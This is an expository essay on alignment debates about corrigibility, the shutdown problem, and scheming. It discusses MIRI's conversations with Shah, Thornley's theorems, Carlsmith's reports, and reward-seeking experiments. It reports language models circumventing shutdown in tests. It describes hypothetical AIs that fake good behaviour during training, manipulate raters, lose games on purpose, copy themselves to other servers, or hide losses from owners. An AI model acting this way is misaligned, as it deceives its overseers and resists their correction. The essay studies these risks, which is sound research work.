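On 6 November Shah said he wanted corrigibility so that developers could specify how an AI should find out which outcomes to produce, instead of specifying the outcomes themselves. Yudkowsky said that he had invented the concept and chosen the name "corrigibility" after asking people to suggest names, and that he meant something different by it, namely the motives that would keep a system "from wanting to kill you after you didn't build it exactly right". Soares likewise said that corrigibility is for surviving mistakes, and that developers with a CIRL agent that reliably learns what is good could simply run it.

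Shah recalled that he and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, used to treat MIRI's and Christiano's concepts of corrigibility as separate. Yudkowsky looked at Christiano's essay on corrigibility and thought the two of them meant roughly the same thing. The next day, Shah concluded that everybody had similar behaviour in mind but wanted it for different purposes. MIRI wanted it to survive failures, and others perhaps wanted it to find out what is good.

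Soares did not fully accept this framing, and proposed testing whether an AI would still accept correction once it was strong. A young, weak AI might accept correction because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing what is good, or because it is pursuing something else and resistance would be risky. In the last two cases, it might later refuse. A CIRL agent does not accept correction when it is "old and strong", so by this test it is not corrigible.

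The participants resolved more than their tone suggests. Shah withdrew CIRL as an example of corrigibility in MIRI's sense. He still wanted to establish that an AI can learn what is good while maximising expected utility, and Ngo said they all agreed on that. Yudkowsky had described a similar idea in 2001. Soares said that asking an AI to help work out what people want had long been part of the plan, but was a separate problem from corrigibility.

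They still disagreed about how unnatural a corrigible planner is. Shah asked whether Soares or Yudkowsky, if made more intelligent, would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and stayed open to the aliens' corrections. Soares said he could but would not want to. Yudkowsky likewise said he could corrigibly help the Babyeaters, aliens in one of his stories who eat their own children, if somebody paid him enough, but he would rather they stopped eating babies.

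Shah took this to mean that the danger came from a badly motivated planner, and asked why a well-motivated one was so unlikely. Soares answered that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit", and that he would consider the problem mostly solved if he were given a powerful optimiser that only produced plans for achieving goals corrigibly. This answer weakens the reading of the laser analogy in which effective plans have to resist correction. If a capable planner can write a corrigible plan when motivated to, the difficulty is in training a planner that has this motivation. Shah remained doubtful about that too, and said on 13 November that he didn't believe AGI had to be coherent in a way that would stop corrigibility from working.

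### Thornley's theorems

Thornley, who had argued in 2023 that no coherence theorem requires agents to maximise expected utility, later worked on shutdown. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. MIRI's 2015 results were about agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley proves three theorems that apply more widely. The first has six conditions:

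- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step after each action, and takes this into account.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes that it values equally.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

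If such an agent can manipulate the button without giving up anything it values, it will try to prevent a press when it prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed, and to cause one when it prefers what happens after a press.

The second theorem shows that a useful agent will rarely be neutral between the two. It adds the condition of completeness, which rules out gaps in the agent's preferences. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life. This means at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life can be ties, and the agent has a preference in at least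 30.

The third theorem is about patience. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to control the shutdown button, but impatient agents are not much use for long projects.

One could break the third condition by training the agent to be averse to manipulating the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still find a loophole, as the paperclip program did when it lied to its supervisor. Its aversion might also be too weak to restrain it when it finds an unusually good opportunity.

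The theorems describe agents that already meet the conditions, and don't show that training will produce such agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems also leave out how an agent responds to a request. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He argues that an AI that prefers to keep running may likewise prefer to stop once people ask, either because it cares about their wishes or because the request is evidence of danger. He cites CIRL as a standard solution based on the second reason. He also thinks an AI that sometimes fails to do what we want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after people have urgently told it to stop.

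This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as proof that AI will resist shutdown. It does not show that corrigibility in Yudkowsky's sense is easy, because that kind of corrigibility is meant for an AI whose concern for people, or model of them, has turned out wrong.

Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. The first result fits the arithmetic of 7 and 9, since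 the models had a task and shutdown would interrupt it. The later results suggest that a clear instruction can change what these models are trying to do, though no serious harm was at stake.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

In 2025 Thornley proposed giving up completeness. He would train an agent to meet two conditions:

- It has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, where a life is everything that happens until shutdown.
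- It has no preference between any two lives of different lengths.

Thornley counts an agent as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. To train an agent to choose at random between lives of different lengths, developers would reward it less for repeatedly choosing the same length, and would keep it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices.

An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be useless. But in practice an agent can rarely fix the length of its life, and can only make some lengths more likely. Thornley therefore adds the condition that agents don't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between them. He expects competent agents to meet this condition anyway. Someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream wheel equally, for example, won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.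 The argument also requires that resisting shutdown uses up time or resources, as it nearly always will.

The planner from the start of this section shows how the conditions work together. Suppose prevention almost always succeeds but can fail.

| Action | Value if shutdown comes early | Value if it runs to the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Prevent shutdown | −1 | 9 | about 9 |

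An ordinary planner compares the averages and prevents shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life. Leaving the switch alone is better by 1 in both columns, so the agent leaves it alone. It ignores that prevention makes the second column much more likely.

This would be true even if the agent cared only about paperclips. Unlike CIRL, the proposal therefore serves the purpose Yudkowsky had in mind for corrigibility. Developers would have to get one fairly simple property right on the first attempt, and could then shut the agent down and correct its other aims. Thornley admits some exceptions. An agent might happen to build its factory on top of the only off switch. It might also arrange in advance for a robot to keep it running only if it gets good news, which would raise the average value of its longer lives. He expects such arrangements to be rare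 because they too use resources.

The main objection is that the agent will perform badly whenever its actions affect how long it runs. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley himself gives a similar example, in which an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1% chance of shutdown afterwards, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it is still running, it earns another $100. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down.

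Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained agents this way to collect coins on small grids, and Thorstad reports that these agents scored close to the maximum on the researchers' measure of usefulness. But the measure compares an agent only with the best possible result for a run of the same length, so an agent that ends its run early and misses most of the coins can still get a perfect score. Thorstad points out that there is no limit to how many coins such an agent could miss.

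Thornley replies that the thief at least lets people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to value honesty. He also notes that shutdown can mean only the arrival of a particular signal, so a robot can still avoid other dangers, such as being hit by a car. These replies make the proposal more attractive for tasks where a premature shutdown is a nuisance, but they help less with a pivotal act, where a long project has to succeed in time. Retraining can add a penalty for theft, but the agent will still risk the whole project for any small gain that its developers did not think to penalise.

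## A strong planner aimed at good ends

Thornley's agent would let people shut it down even if its other aims were bad. Shah put more hope in giving an AI good aims. He came closer than Ngo to accepting MIRI's account of consequentialism, so misunderstanding that word cannot explain why he was much more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

### What Shah accepted

On 6 November Shah sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their September debate. Shah (2022) published a revised version in the Alignment Newsletter on 23 January. It sets out Yudkowsky's argument in that debate in four steps:

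1. Developers will very probably keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either AI destroys the world or somebody uses it for a pivotal act first.
2. In both cases the AI must make plans with very large effects. The simplest way to get such plans is consequentialist reasoning, and long lists of shallow rules are unlikely to be enough.
3. Developers select AI systems for impressive results, so they will eventually get systems that plan in this way. But the selection does not determine what the plans are for, and most goals give a reason to seek survival and power. We should therefore expect a catastrophe by default.
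4. None of the methods people have suggested seems to prevent this.

The second step is about goals in the search sense, and the third is about what the goals are. Shah declared his "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build AI that produces such plans. He then gave three reasons for being more optimistic:

- Many measures would not solve the problem but would raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes fatal. They might hold until somebody carries out a pivotal act.
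- Planning is dangerous only if it serves a bad goal, and it might serve a good enough one without much work on alignment.
- People will coordinate to some extent and avoid the riskiest things.

Shah called the first two possibilities only "non-trivially probable", but he needed just one of the three to be enough. If each had an independent 30% chance, the probability that at least one would be enough is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. The chances are not really independent, though, because if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thought, partial measures gain less time and a good goal is also less likely. The true probability could therefore be much closer to 30%.

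Shah and Yudkowsky said little about coordination, but Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard coordination would be.

### AI that helps people understand AI

When Yudkowsky asked what a safely narrow AI could do for alignment research, Shah gave three examples. An AI assistant could run experiments on a neural network and give its parts names that people understand. It could rewrite the network as a readable computer program. Or it could search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, for developers to use in training or testing. Shah thought an assistant could do this without being very general or consequentialist, as long as it knew a lot about how networks represent human concepts.

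Yudkowsky replied that he could think of any number of such ideas, and that at the usual success rate of 5%, testing 60 of them might yield three that work. He said better insight would give people stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that training on the bad inputs does change the AI. Yudkowsky said methods like this had always been part of the plan, but he did not expect them to be enough. Shah concluded that they were really disagreeing about how hard alignment is.

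### Whether planning has a separate aim

Shah's draft had predicted catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". In Shah and Yudkowsky's log, Yudkowsky replied that this was not his "ontology", meaning the concepts he uses to divide up the problem. He added that he didn't go around discarding huge parts of the space of solutions, and suggested writing "by default" instead. Shah asked if he should also change the sentence saying that selection does not constrain the goals, since something like it seemed crucial to the argument. Yudkowsky does not answer in the log. The published summary drops the "unless" phrase and keeps the sentence about selection.

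On 7 November Yudkowsky listed several things developers might try. They could train an AI to avoid large effects, or show it many examples of safe instructions being obeyed. They could also make it search less hard than it can, or write a program that detects when its internal activity leaves the range seen in training. The last two limit how the AI thinks without giving it a better goal. Yudkowsky doubted that any of these would save the world, but "unless" would have ruled some of them out by definition, which explains the complaint about discarding solutions.

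He did not explain what he would use instead of a planner with a goal. The case for separating the planner from the goal starts with the paperclip machine, where the same search worked for whatever S rewarded. Yudkowsky relied on a similar idea when Shah asked why scientists don't try to take over the world to do the best possible science. Part of his answer was that a smart person who pursues X for the sake of Y can avoid damaging Y simply by predicting which forms of X lead to Y. This works for any Y, including a good one.

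The argument against this is that nobody writes S for a neural network. Training changes the whole network to get better results, so its ways of thinking and its motives develop together. Curiosity, for example, is both a child's desire to know how things work and a large part of how the child learns, so nobody could replace it with another motive without changing the learning too. Yudkowsky similarly described powerful thinking as what emerges when many fragments produced by training mix coherently. If he is right, there may be no separate place where developers can set the aim.

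Both cases can be correct, because equally good planners can have different aims even if developers cannot choose the aim of the one they have trained. Shah suggested that training might still produce a good aim, because an AGI would already understand human concepts from its early training, and feedback might only have to connect the right ones to its choices. But he said his optimism came more from doubting that an AGI had to be so coherent that corrigibility would not work.

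### Something Zero

Shah complained that stories of catastrophe were vague about how people would have built a misaligned superintelligence and why its aims would be bad enough to cause extinction. He doubted that part of the story, though he could imagine such a system designing a pathogen or nanomachines. Yudkowsky pointed to MuZero and said, "Suppose something a lot like this scaled."

He called the imaginary system Something Zero. It plays all the video games, predicts text and images, solves computer-generated puzzles and does physical tasks with robots and webcams. Its makers argue about whether to let it trade shares. Meanwhile, they keep finding ways to get better performance from less computing power, and the system starts talking to people and trying to manipulate them.

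Shah asked what had caused this. Yudkowsky answered that the games had improved its planning, while the puzzles and physical tasks had taught it to bring its knowledge together. Hundreds of terabytes of web pages had taught it about the "Things That Generate Text", which are people. It had then worked out that people affected some of its tasks. Suppose somebody watching through a webcam decides whether a robot has stacked some crates properly. The system can get a better mark by improving its stacking or by sending that person a message that makes them more lenient. Yudkowsky compared this to planning around the Goombas, the small enemies that a player stomps on in *Super Mario Bros.*

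Shah accepted that something like this would happen eventually, though perhaps less quickly, and thought the programmers might take it as a warning. Yudkowsky agreed that people at a company like DeepMind might well see it that way, but said they would have no way to fix the problem. Training away the visible manipulation would not change what caused it, and AGI would keep getting easier for others to build.

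They also could not train the system on the dangerous task itself. Yudkowsky imagined asking it for a billion nanomachine systems and penalizing the ones that wiped out humanity. The first one from a superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to penalize it. Even if people survived, reinforcement learning needs some good designs to reward, and people might not be able to recognize them.

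Yudkowsky and Shah returned to the scenario on 13 November. Yudkowsky said the system would remove people for the same reason it stomps on Goombas, because it has some goal and they are in the way. Shah agreed, provided the goal was misaligned, and asked what the goal was and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky thought this was very hard to guess in advance, just as nobody could have predicted humans from knowing that natural selection favours descendants. He offered to make up some "weird false specifics", but Shah didn't expect them to change his mind. The scenario gives a believable route from playing games to manipulating people, but it doesn't explain why a system would still have a harmful goal after developers had also trained it on human judgements.

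### What carries over to dangerous tasks

Shah had suggested that kind of training on 6 November. The AI might write replies to emails and social media posts, and users would say which replies were better. Yudkowsky described this as training where the AI is too weak to do damage or to fool the people rating it. A pivotal act is far outside those conditions. He added that the AI's thinking would by then be unlike anything it had done in training, so whatever had kept it well behaved might stop working.

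Shah replied that this gave no particular reason to expect safety, but no huge reason to expect danger either. He pointed out that training robots to drive only blue cars would not ensure they drove red ones badly. Yudkowsky agreed that abilities can carry over to very different settings, since humans evolved on the savannah and have travelled into space. He said the problem was that "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". MIRI's index describes the whole log with much the same claim, that alignment generalises less readily than capabilities.

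The next day, Soares argued more fully that thinking which works across many domains has a fairly simple structure, and that training constantly rewards it. He said the values people want an AI to pursue have no simple boundary, are not contained in the training problems, and are much further from what training rewards. Suppose an AI moves from answering emails to running a chemical plant. If it plans badly, pumps fail and it can learn from the failure, but the pumps run just as well if it has a slightly wrong idea of what the owners want.

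Shah answered that internet text contains a lot about human values, and that feedback from people is not very far from them. This is a good reply to the claim that training has little to do with values. It helps less with the chemical plant, because an AI can know what its owners want without acting on it. But the plant example shows only that a new situation will not correct a wrong aim. It gives no reason to expect a good aim to go wrong there. Much therefore depends on how accurate the aim is when training ends, and on how large an error would have to be to prove fatal.

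In the question-and-answer thread after the series, Christiano wrote that an alignment method that fails will typically work until the AI can outwit its overseers. Shah basically agreed. Such a method would appear to work as long as people could still replace it.

### The missing step

On 14 November Shah said that one part of the argument was circular. When he asked why an AI would have misaligned goals, he often got a description of what a capable planner would do if it had them. He was happy to assume that a system able to carry out a pivotal act could also cause a catastrophe if it wanted to. He listed four arguments that might supply the missing step, without saying that he agreed with them:

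- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned.
- The feedback people give is unlikely to express the right goal, and even small errors are fatal.
- Many bad goals fit even good feedback, because the AI might behave well until it could take over.
- Humans, the one example of this kind of intelligence, do not pursue what evolution selected them for.

Yudkowsky answered on 21 February 2022 because he did not want the series to end on a major unanswered question. He gave two kinds of reason, both close to arguments on Shah's list. First, training produces planners whose aims only happen to fit the training objective under training conditions. When the planners become powerful enough to work under very different conditions, their planning ability carries over much further than the match between their aims and the objective. Second, human ratings contain systematic errors, which a system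 also learns if it learns to predict the ratings perfectly.

Suppose users compare possible replies to 1,000 messages. In 950 cases they choose the reply that helps them most, and in 50 they choose one that flatters them. An AI that always gives the most helpful reply matches their choices 95% of the time. An AI that gives whatever reply they would choose matches them every time, so training favours it. More ratings of the same kind would not correct the error. Yudkowsky added that an AI that tried manipulating the raters would correctly find that this produced higher ratings. He thought a superintelligence would be fatal even if training gave it exactly this objective.

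His answer supplies the step Shah had found missing, but it assumes that the raters are much weaker than the system. Shah had proposed in November that a person helped by one AI could judge another. In his example, two copies of a network answer a question and argue about it, and a person decides which answer is better. The first questions are about mathematical theorems, and the last are about what to do next in a pivotal act.

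Yudkowsky asked what should happen if two AIs each called the other's plan murderous. Shah thought that if the training generalised perfectly, people should be able to follow the reasoning for the right plan step by step. They did not settle whether this would be safe, because Yudkowsky did not believe that a system trained this way on text would learn to design nanomachines before a more dangerous system ended the world.

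### How confident to be

Shah found Yudkowsky's confidence the most confusing part of his view. Shah usually agreed that people would have to solve each problem to guarantee safety, but not that they would almost certainly die without a solution.

Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets, which explode unless engineers control every part, because the heat and strain are large relative to what the materials can bear. Designers who are wrong about a rocket rarely find that it was stronger than they thought. This is a good reason to expect early designs to fail. But rocket engineers can learn from an explosion, so Shah asked whether AI that people can still control would teach them much about superintelligence, and he mostly thought it would. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something, but that the researchers who hoped in the 1950s to make great progress on AI in one summer learned only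 that it was harder than they had hoped.

In the question-and-answer thread, Shah said that when he imagined things going well, researchers usually found a cheap way to align AI, everyone used it, and regulation caught those who didn't. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this was a pivotal act performed with "magical low-cost alignment". Shah was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but he did not claim that the approach in his own story about AI debates was safe. In comments on the log, he put the chance of doom in that story at perhaps 30%, though he called the figure very unstable and found 50% plausible too.

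### Aiming for less than perfect values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, took a position between the two in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He was responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, the book argues that current methods produce AI with a tangle of alien drives, that the world best satisfying those drives would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence could take over and create that world.

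Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be alien. He also accepts that very strong optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he wants developers to build AI that follows instructions safely and works towards distant outcomes only when told to, rather than AI with long-term goals of its own. He compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it.

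This AI would still be a strong planner, so it must reject any plan to seize power. Carlsmith argues that motives for rejecting plans can be less exact than motives for choosing the whole future. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is as safe as an honest one unless schmonesty and honesty differ in a case that matters. Similarly, a program that uses an odd standard for cats can still recognise most pictures of them, but the oddity would matter more if the program had to make the most catlike picture possible.

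How much error is tolerable depends on how many dangerous options the AI has. An AI that wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 1,000 will almost certainly reject a single harmful plan, but if it searches through 10,000 that would all help with its task, it will accept about ten. Carlsmith considers this a serious problem, and wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as train its motives. He also doubts that absolute prohibitions would work. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when the gain is large enough, and one that gives it too much may be too cautious to be useful.

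Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations unlike its training, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith suggests making AI more intelligent only while it has no way to seize power, and then training and testing it at that level before giving it riskier work. This partly answers what Yudkowsky told Shah about unfamiliar thoughts, because the AI would already have been thinking at that level in training. An important difference would remain, because the riskier work might give the AI its first real chance to seize power.

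According to Carlsmith, people have argued that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but nobody has argued in similar detail that slightly wrong motives for rejecting power lead to catastrophe. He takes some comfort from current AI systems, which follow instructions fairly well in situations their training did not cover. He complains that people worried about alignment often count strange failures as evidence and ignore the successes. The complaint is fair, but the successes come from systems that could not have taken over the world.

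He also says that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to treat wanting things and consequentialism as nearly the same idea, because both involve steering persistently towards an outcome. He thinks they say too little about how far into the future an AI's wants extend. A company may well want an AI that can pursue profits for several years, but it has little reason to want one that cares about every future galaxy.

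Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in AI that is smarter than people. Like Shah, he hopes imperfect methods will work for long enough, in his case until AI of intermediate ability has helped find better ones. In his earlier essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he writes that the move to dangerous work would be much easier if developers could get the AI to follow instructions where mistakes are harmless and make sure it is not faking its good behaviour there.

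## A model that plays along during training

Carlsmith's approach depends on knowing that an AI is not faking its good behaviour. An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training or testing to gain power or keep its own aims for later. Shah mentioned this possibility in November 2021, when he listed reasons an AI might have bad goals despite good feedback. MIRI's argument mostly did not depend on scheming, because Soares thought that a plan able to succeed in almost any conditions was frightening even if its author deceived nobody. But someone who took "consequentialism" as a claim about what an AI wants could easily read MIRI's argument as predicting scheming.

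### From planning to scheming

A model has to meet five conditions before it schemes, and each needs its own support.

| Condition | What could bring it about |
|---|---|
| The model can plan towards outcomes | Training on tasks that are too hard for memorised rules |
| It uses this ability for an aim of its own | Rewards that fit several aims, including ones the developers did not intend |
| The aim holds across contexts and beyond the current task | Training on many kinds of task, or on very long ones |
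| It knows that it is in training | Text about AI in its training data, and clues in the tasks |
| It judges that good behaviour now serves the aim | A belief that developers would otherwise change it, and that a better chance will come later |

A schemer needs a goal in the motive sense, and the goal has to be about something that happens after training. A goal in the plan sense gives a model only the ability to plan. If a model keeps writing business plans that succeed whatever the competition does, it can probably plan. But Ngo's planner that only answers hypothetical questions could write the same plans, and it has no aim to protect by behaving well. The search sense adds little, since a chess program searches far ahead without trying to impress its programmers.

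Suppose a model wants paperclips while its developers are training it to answer customers' questions. It could misuse an order form now and gain 100 clips, but the developers would notice and retrain it until it no longer wanted clips. If it behaves well, it expects a 1% chance of running a factory after its release and making a million clips. Behaving well therefore gives it an expected 10,000 clips, so it plays along.

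This result holds only under certain assumptions. If the model cares only about clips made during the current task, the factory is worth nothing to it. If further training would probably change its aim even if it behaved well, and there is only a 0.5% chance that it still wants clips when it is released, good behaviour is worth only 50 clips. And if it does not know that it is in training, it has no reason to expect retraining. A better planner would calculate more reliably, but it might conclude that playing along was pointless.

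Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a subjective probability of about 25% that a model will perform well in training substantially because this helps it, or other AIs, to gain power later. The estimate assumes that the model is somewhat more capable than people, plans and pursues goals coherently, and understands its own situation, including that it is being trained. It also assumes that developers trained the model with ordinary methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that such a model will exist would put the probability that one will exist and behave this way at 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%.

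Carlsmith also warns that a model can fake good behaviour without scheming in his sense. It may care only about its reward for the current episode, the stretch of work that the reward covers. If the episode is a month of running a shop, the model might hide losses from the shop's owner until the month ends, or even try to escape human control to secure the reward.

### "Don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing"

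In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked Yudkowsky why an AI would learn to fake good behaviour when most children learn to be good. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023) begins with the example of a child whose parents punish stealing. The child might learn "don't steal" or only "don't get caught stealing", and most people acquire some genuine aversion to theft. Alexander understood Yudkowsky to expect that AIs would learn only to avoid getting caught, and would steal freely once nobody could punish them.

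Yudkowsky replied that this would be one of several things to go wrong. He compared moral upbringing to the way cold weather makes some animals grow thicker fur. The cold has this effect only because the species already has the machinery for it, and another species might just freeze. In his view, punishment makes children moral by activating what evolution has built into them. He cited experiments in which people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers.

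Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old might try both rules but be so bad at predicting when a parent will notice that only "never steal" works. Suppose a theft is worth 1 if nobody notices and −5 if the thief gets caught. A child who gets caught 80% of the time loses 3.8 per theft on average. An adult who would get caught only 10% of the time would gain 0.4, but somebody who stopped stealing at age five never finds this out. Yudkowsky accepted that something like this could happen with a forbidden button, but thought people have too many instincts about theft for it to be the whole story.

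If Alexander was right, developers might be able to teach a model honesty while it is too weak to cheat successfully. But reinforcement learning keeps trying variations. If training continues after the model has become good at cheating, the model may stumble on a successful theft and be rewarded for it, which the adult's habit of not stealing prevents.

Alexander also asked whether engineers could copy the structure that makes children internalise rules. Yudkowsky pointed to the genetic bottleneck, which Ngo had raised in 2021. Yudkowsky estimated that the genome has only about 7.5 megabytes to specify the wiring of a brain, which then learns during childhood. He said that no choice of reward would make gradient descent on a far larger network produce anything like an evolved human. Alexander realised that he had been treating evolution and childhood as one process. Yudkowsky's argument is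 a good reason not to assume that an AI will become honest the way children do, but it doesn't show that the AI will learn "don't get caught" instead.

### A blender and a Go program

Alexander then asked which AI systems Yudkowsky counted as consequentialists. He imagined an AI that learns to play Minecraft, a game of building and survival, from rewards for finding diamonds or killing dragons. It might plan for whichever reward came next, or it might develop separate drives for food and tools, as humans did.

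Yudkowsky thought that a specialised player built like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo would plan for something close to the rewarded achievements. It might have odd blind spots, but training would find and remove the ones that mattered in play. He thought developers could possibly get away with training an AI of human-level generality in the same way. They would need test conditions that exactly matched training, rewards that captured everything they wanted, and outputs that could not hurt anyone. He knew of no task meeting these conditions that would save the world. His answer implies that scheming requires a difference between training and later use, since a model that waits for a better opportunity needs later use to provide one.

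Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because it searches through possible moves. He considered GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, far less consequentialist. This puzzled Alexander, because GPT-2 very consistently did one thing, which was to imitate text. Yudkowsky replied that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having that goal. He would suspect some consequentialism in a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter and broke into the fridge for apples, and did so in several different houses.

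AlphaGo's consequentialism was narrow, but Yudkowsky described what a broader version might do without being trained to. It might play badly against people so that they would think they could win and play more games. It might also copy itself onto poorly defended servers to win games there. A program that rewrote its own code to win more often would be another example of broader consequentialism, whether or not its developers had trained it to do this.

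The program that loses on purpose is close to a schemer, since it hides its ability to gain later. But search alone would not produce this behavior. In Yudkowsky's example, training has also given the program the aim of winning as many games as possible, and it has learned enough psychology to predict when people will keep playing. Searching the board harder would not give a Go program that aim. Yudkowsky said that an immensely fast Go program would be a purer consequentialist than AlphaGo, but over the same narrow domain.

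### Counting possible schemers

Models that wanted paperclips, pins or planted trees could all have a reason to play along in training, while the goals of a model that does not scheme have to be harmless. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject the argument that, because far more goals lead to scheming, most models that do well in training will be schemers. They present it as a central argument in Carlsmith's report.

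They reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data. Suppose a network has learned to label 20 pictures correctly as cats or dogs, and sees ten more. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the new pictures, and all of them fit the first 20 labels. If they were equally likely, the network would label all ten correctly only once in 1,024 attempts. Real networks do much better, so we cannot treat everything that fits the training data as equally likely.

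This is a good answer to an argument from counting alone. But *Scheming AIs* also describes routes to scheming that do not rely on counting. In one, a model might pick up an aim that happens to fit its early training, later come to understand its situation, and then behave well to protect that aim.

Belrose and Pope also attack "goal realism", the idea that a goal is a real object inside a system, separate from the behaviour it produces. They think it more likely that behaviour comes first and people then attribute goals to make sense of it. In a comment, Belrose called this "an argument in the alternative", needed only if someone still thinks counting can work, and added that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

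Their charge does not apply to a view that places the goal in the plan. A business plan that makes its owner rich in all conditions has no inner object that wants money, and neither does Yudkowsky's time machine. The charge matters more for scheming, because a schemer's aim has to stay the same while its behaviour changes from obedient to disobedient. Even so, the aim doesn't have to be a separate part. Somebody can save for a house for ten years, through three jobs, without having a "house" component in their brain. An argument for scheming needs evidence that a model has a similarly stable aim, and the number of possible aims is not such evidence.

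### Wanting to finish a long task

In 2023 Soares argued that the ability to solve long tasks correlates with "wanting" in a behavioural sense. A system that finishes such a task has to keep returning to it after setbacks, and an observer can call this wanting without assuming the system feels anything. He and Yudkowsky restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

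Suppose an AI agent has a week to move a company's website to a new server. On Tuesday a password expires, and on Thursday a disk fills up. An agent that gives up or forgets what it was doing will fail, so developers who select for completed moves will get agents that persist. This persistence resembles the plan sense of "goal", except that the agent adapts as it goes instead of following a finished plan.

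The argument is convincing about persistence within a task, but it doesn't establish what the agent will do if the company cancels the move, or whether the agent will care about the website a month later. The models that avoided shutdown in Schlatter's tests showed wanting in Soares's sense. But a clear enough instruction nearly always stopped them, so they were probably persisting with the task as they understood it rather than protecting an aim of their own.

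Longer tasks make the difference smaller. An agent given a year to increase a company's profits could behave well for eleven months because it expects fewer checks in the twelfth. It would have most of what a schemer needs, although its employer gave it the aim and the aim would end with the year.

### Pleasing the grader

A persistent aim may also differ from the one developers rewarded. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. It learned to run to the right, which worked as well as seeking the coin until the coin was moved. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such effects using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 new environments. They found that salient features strongly influence how agents behave in unfamiliar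 environments.

For a language model, the substitute could be the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. A model that wants this approval and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

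In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. If both copies then wrote code in the style their documents attributed to the grader, they were putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

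The researchers had tried describing only the grader's preference, but a model might infer that users wanted the same thing, and follow the grader in order to please them. Putting the preferences in a prompt would have caused a different problem, since a capable model may recognise the prompt as a test. They measured the difference between the copies as

gap = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

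where *p* is how often a model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it, and *q* is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it. Unlike a simple difference in percentages, this measure still registers a change when a style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had learned to please. It failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute the failure to weak training.

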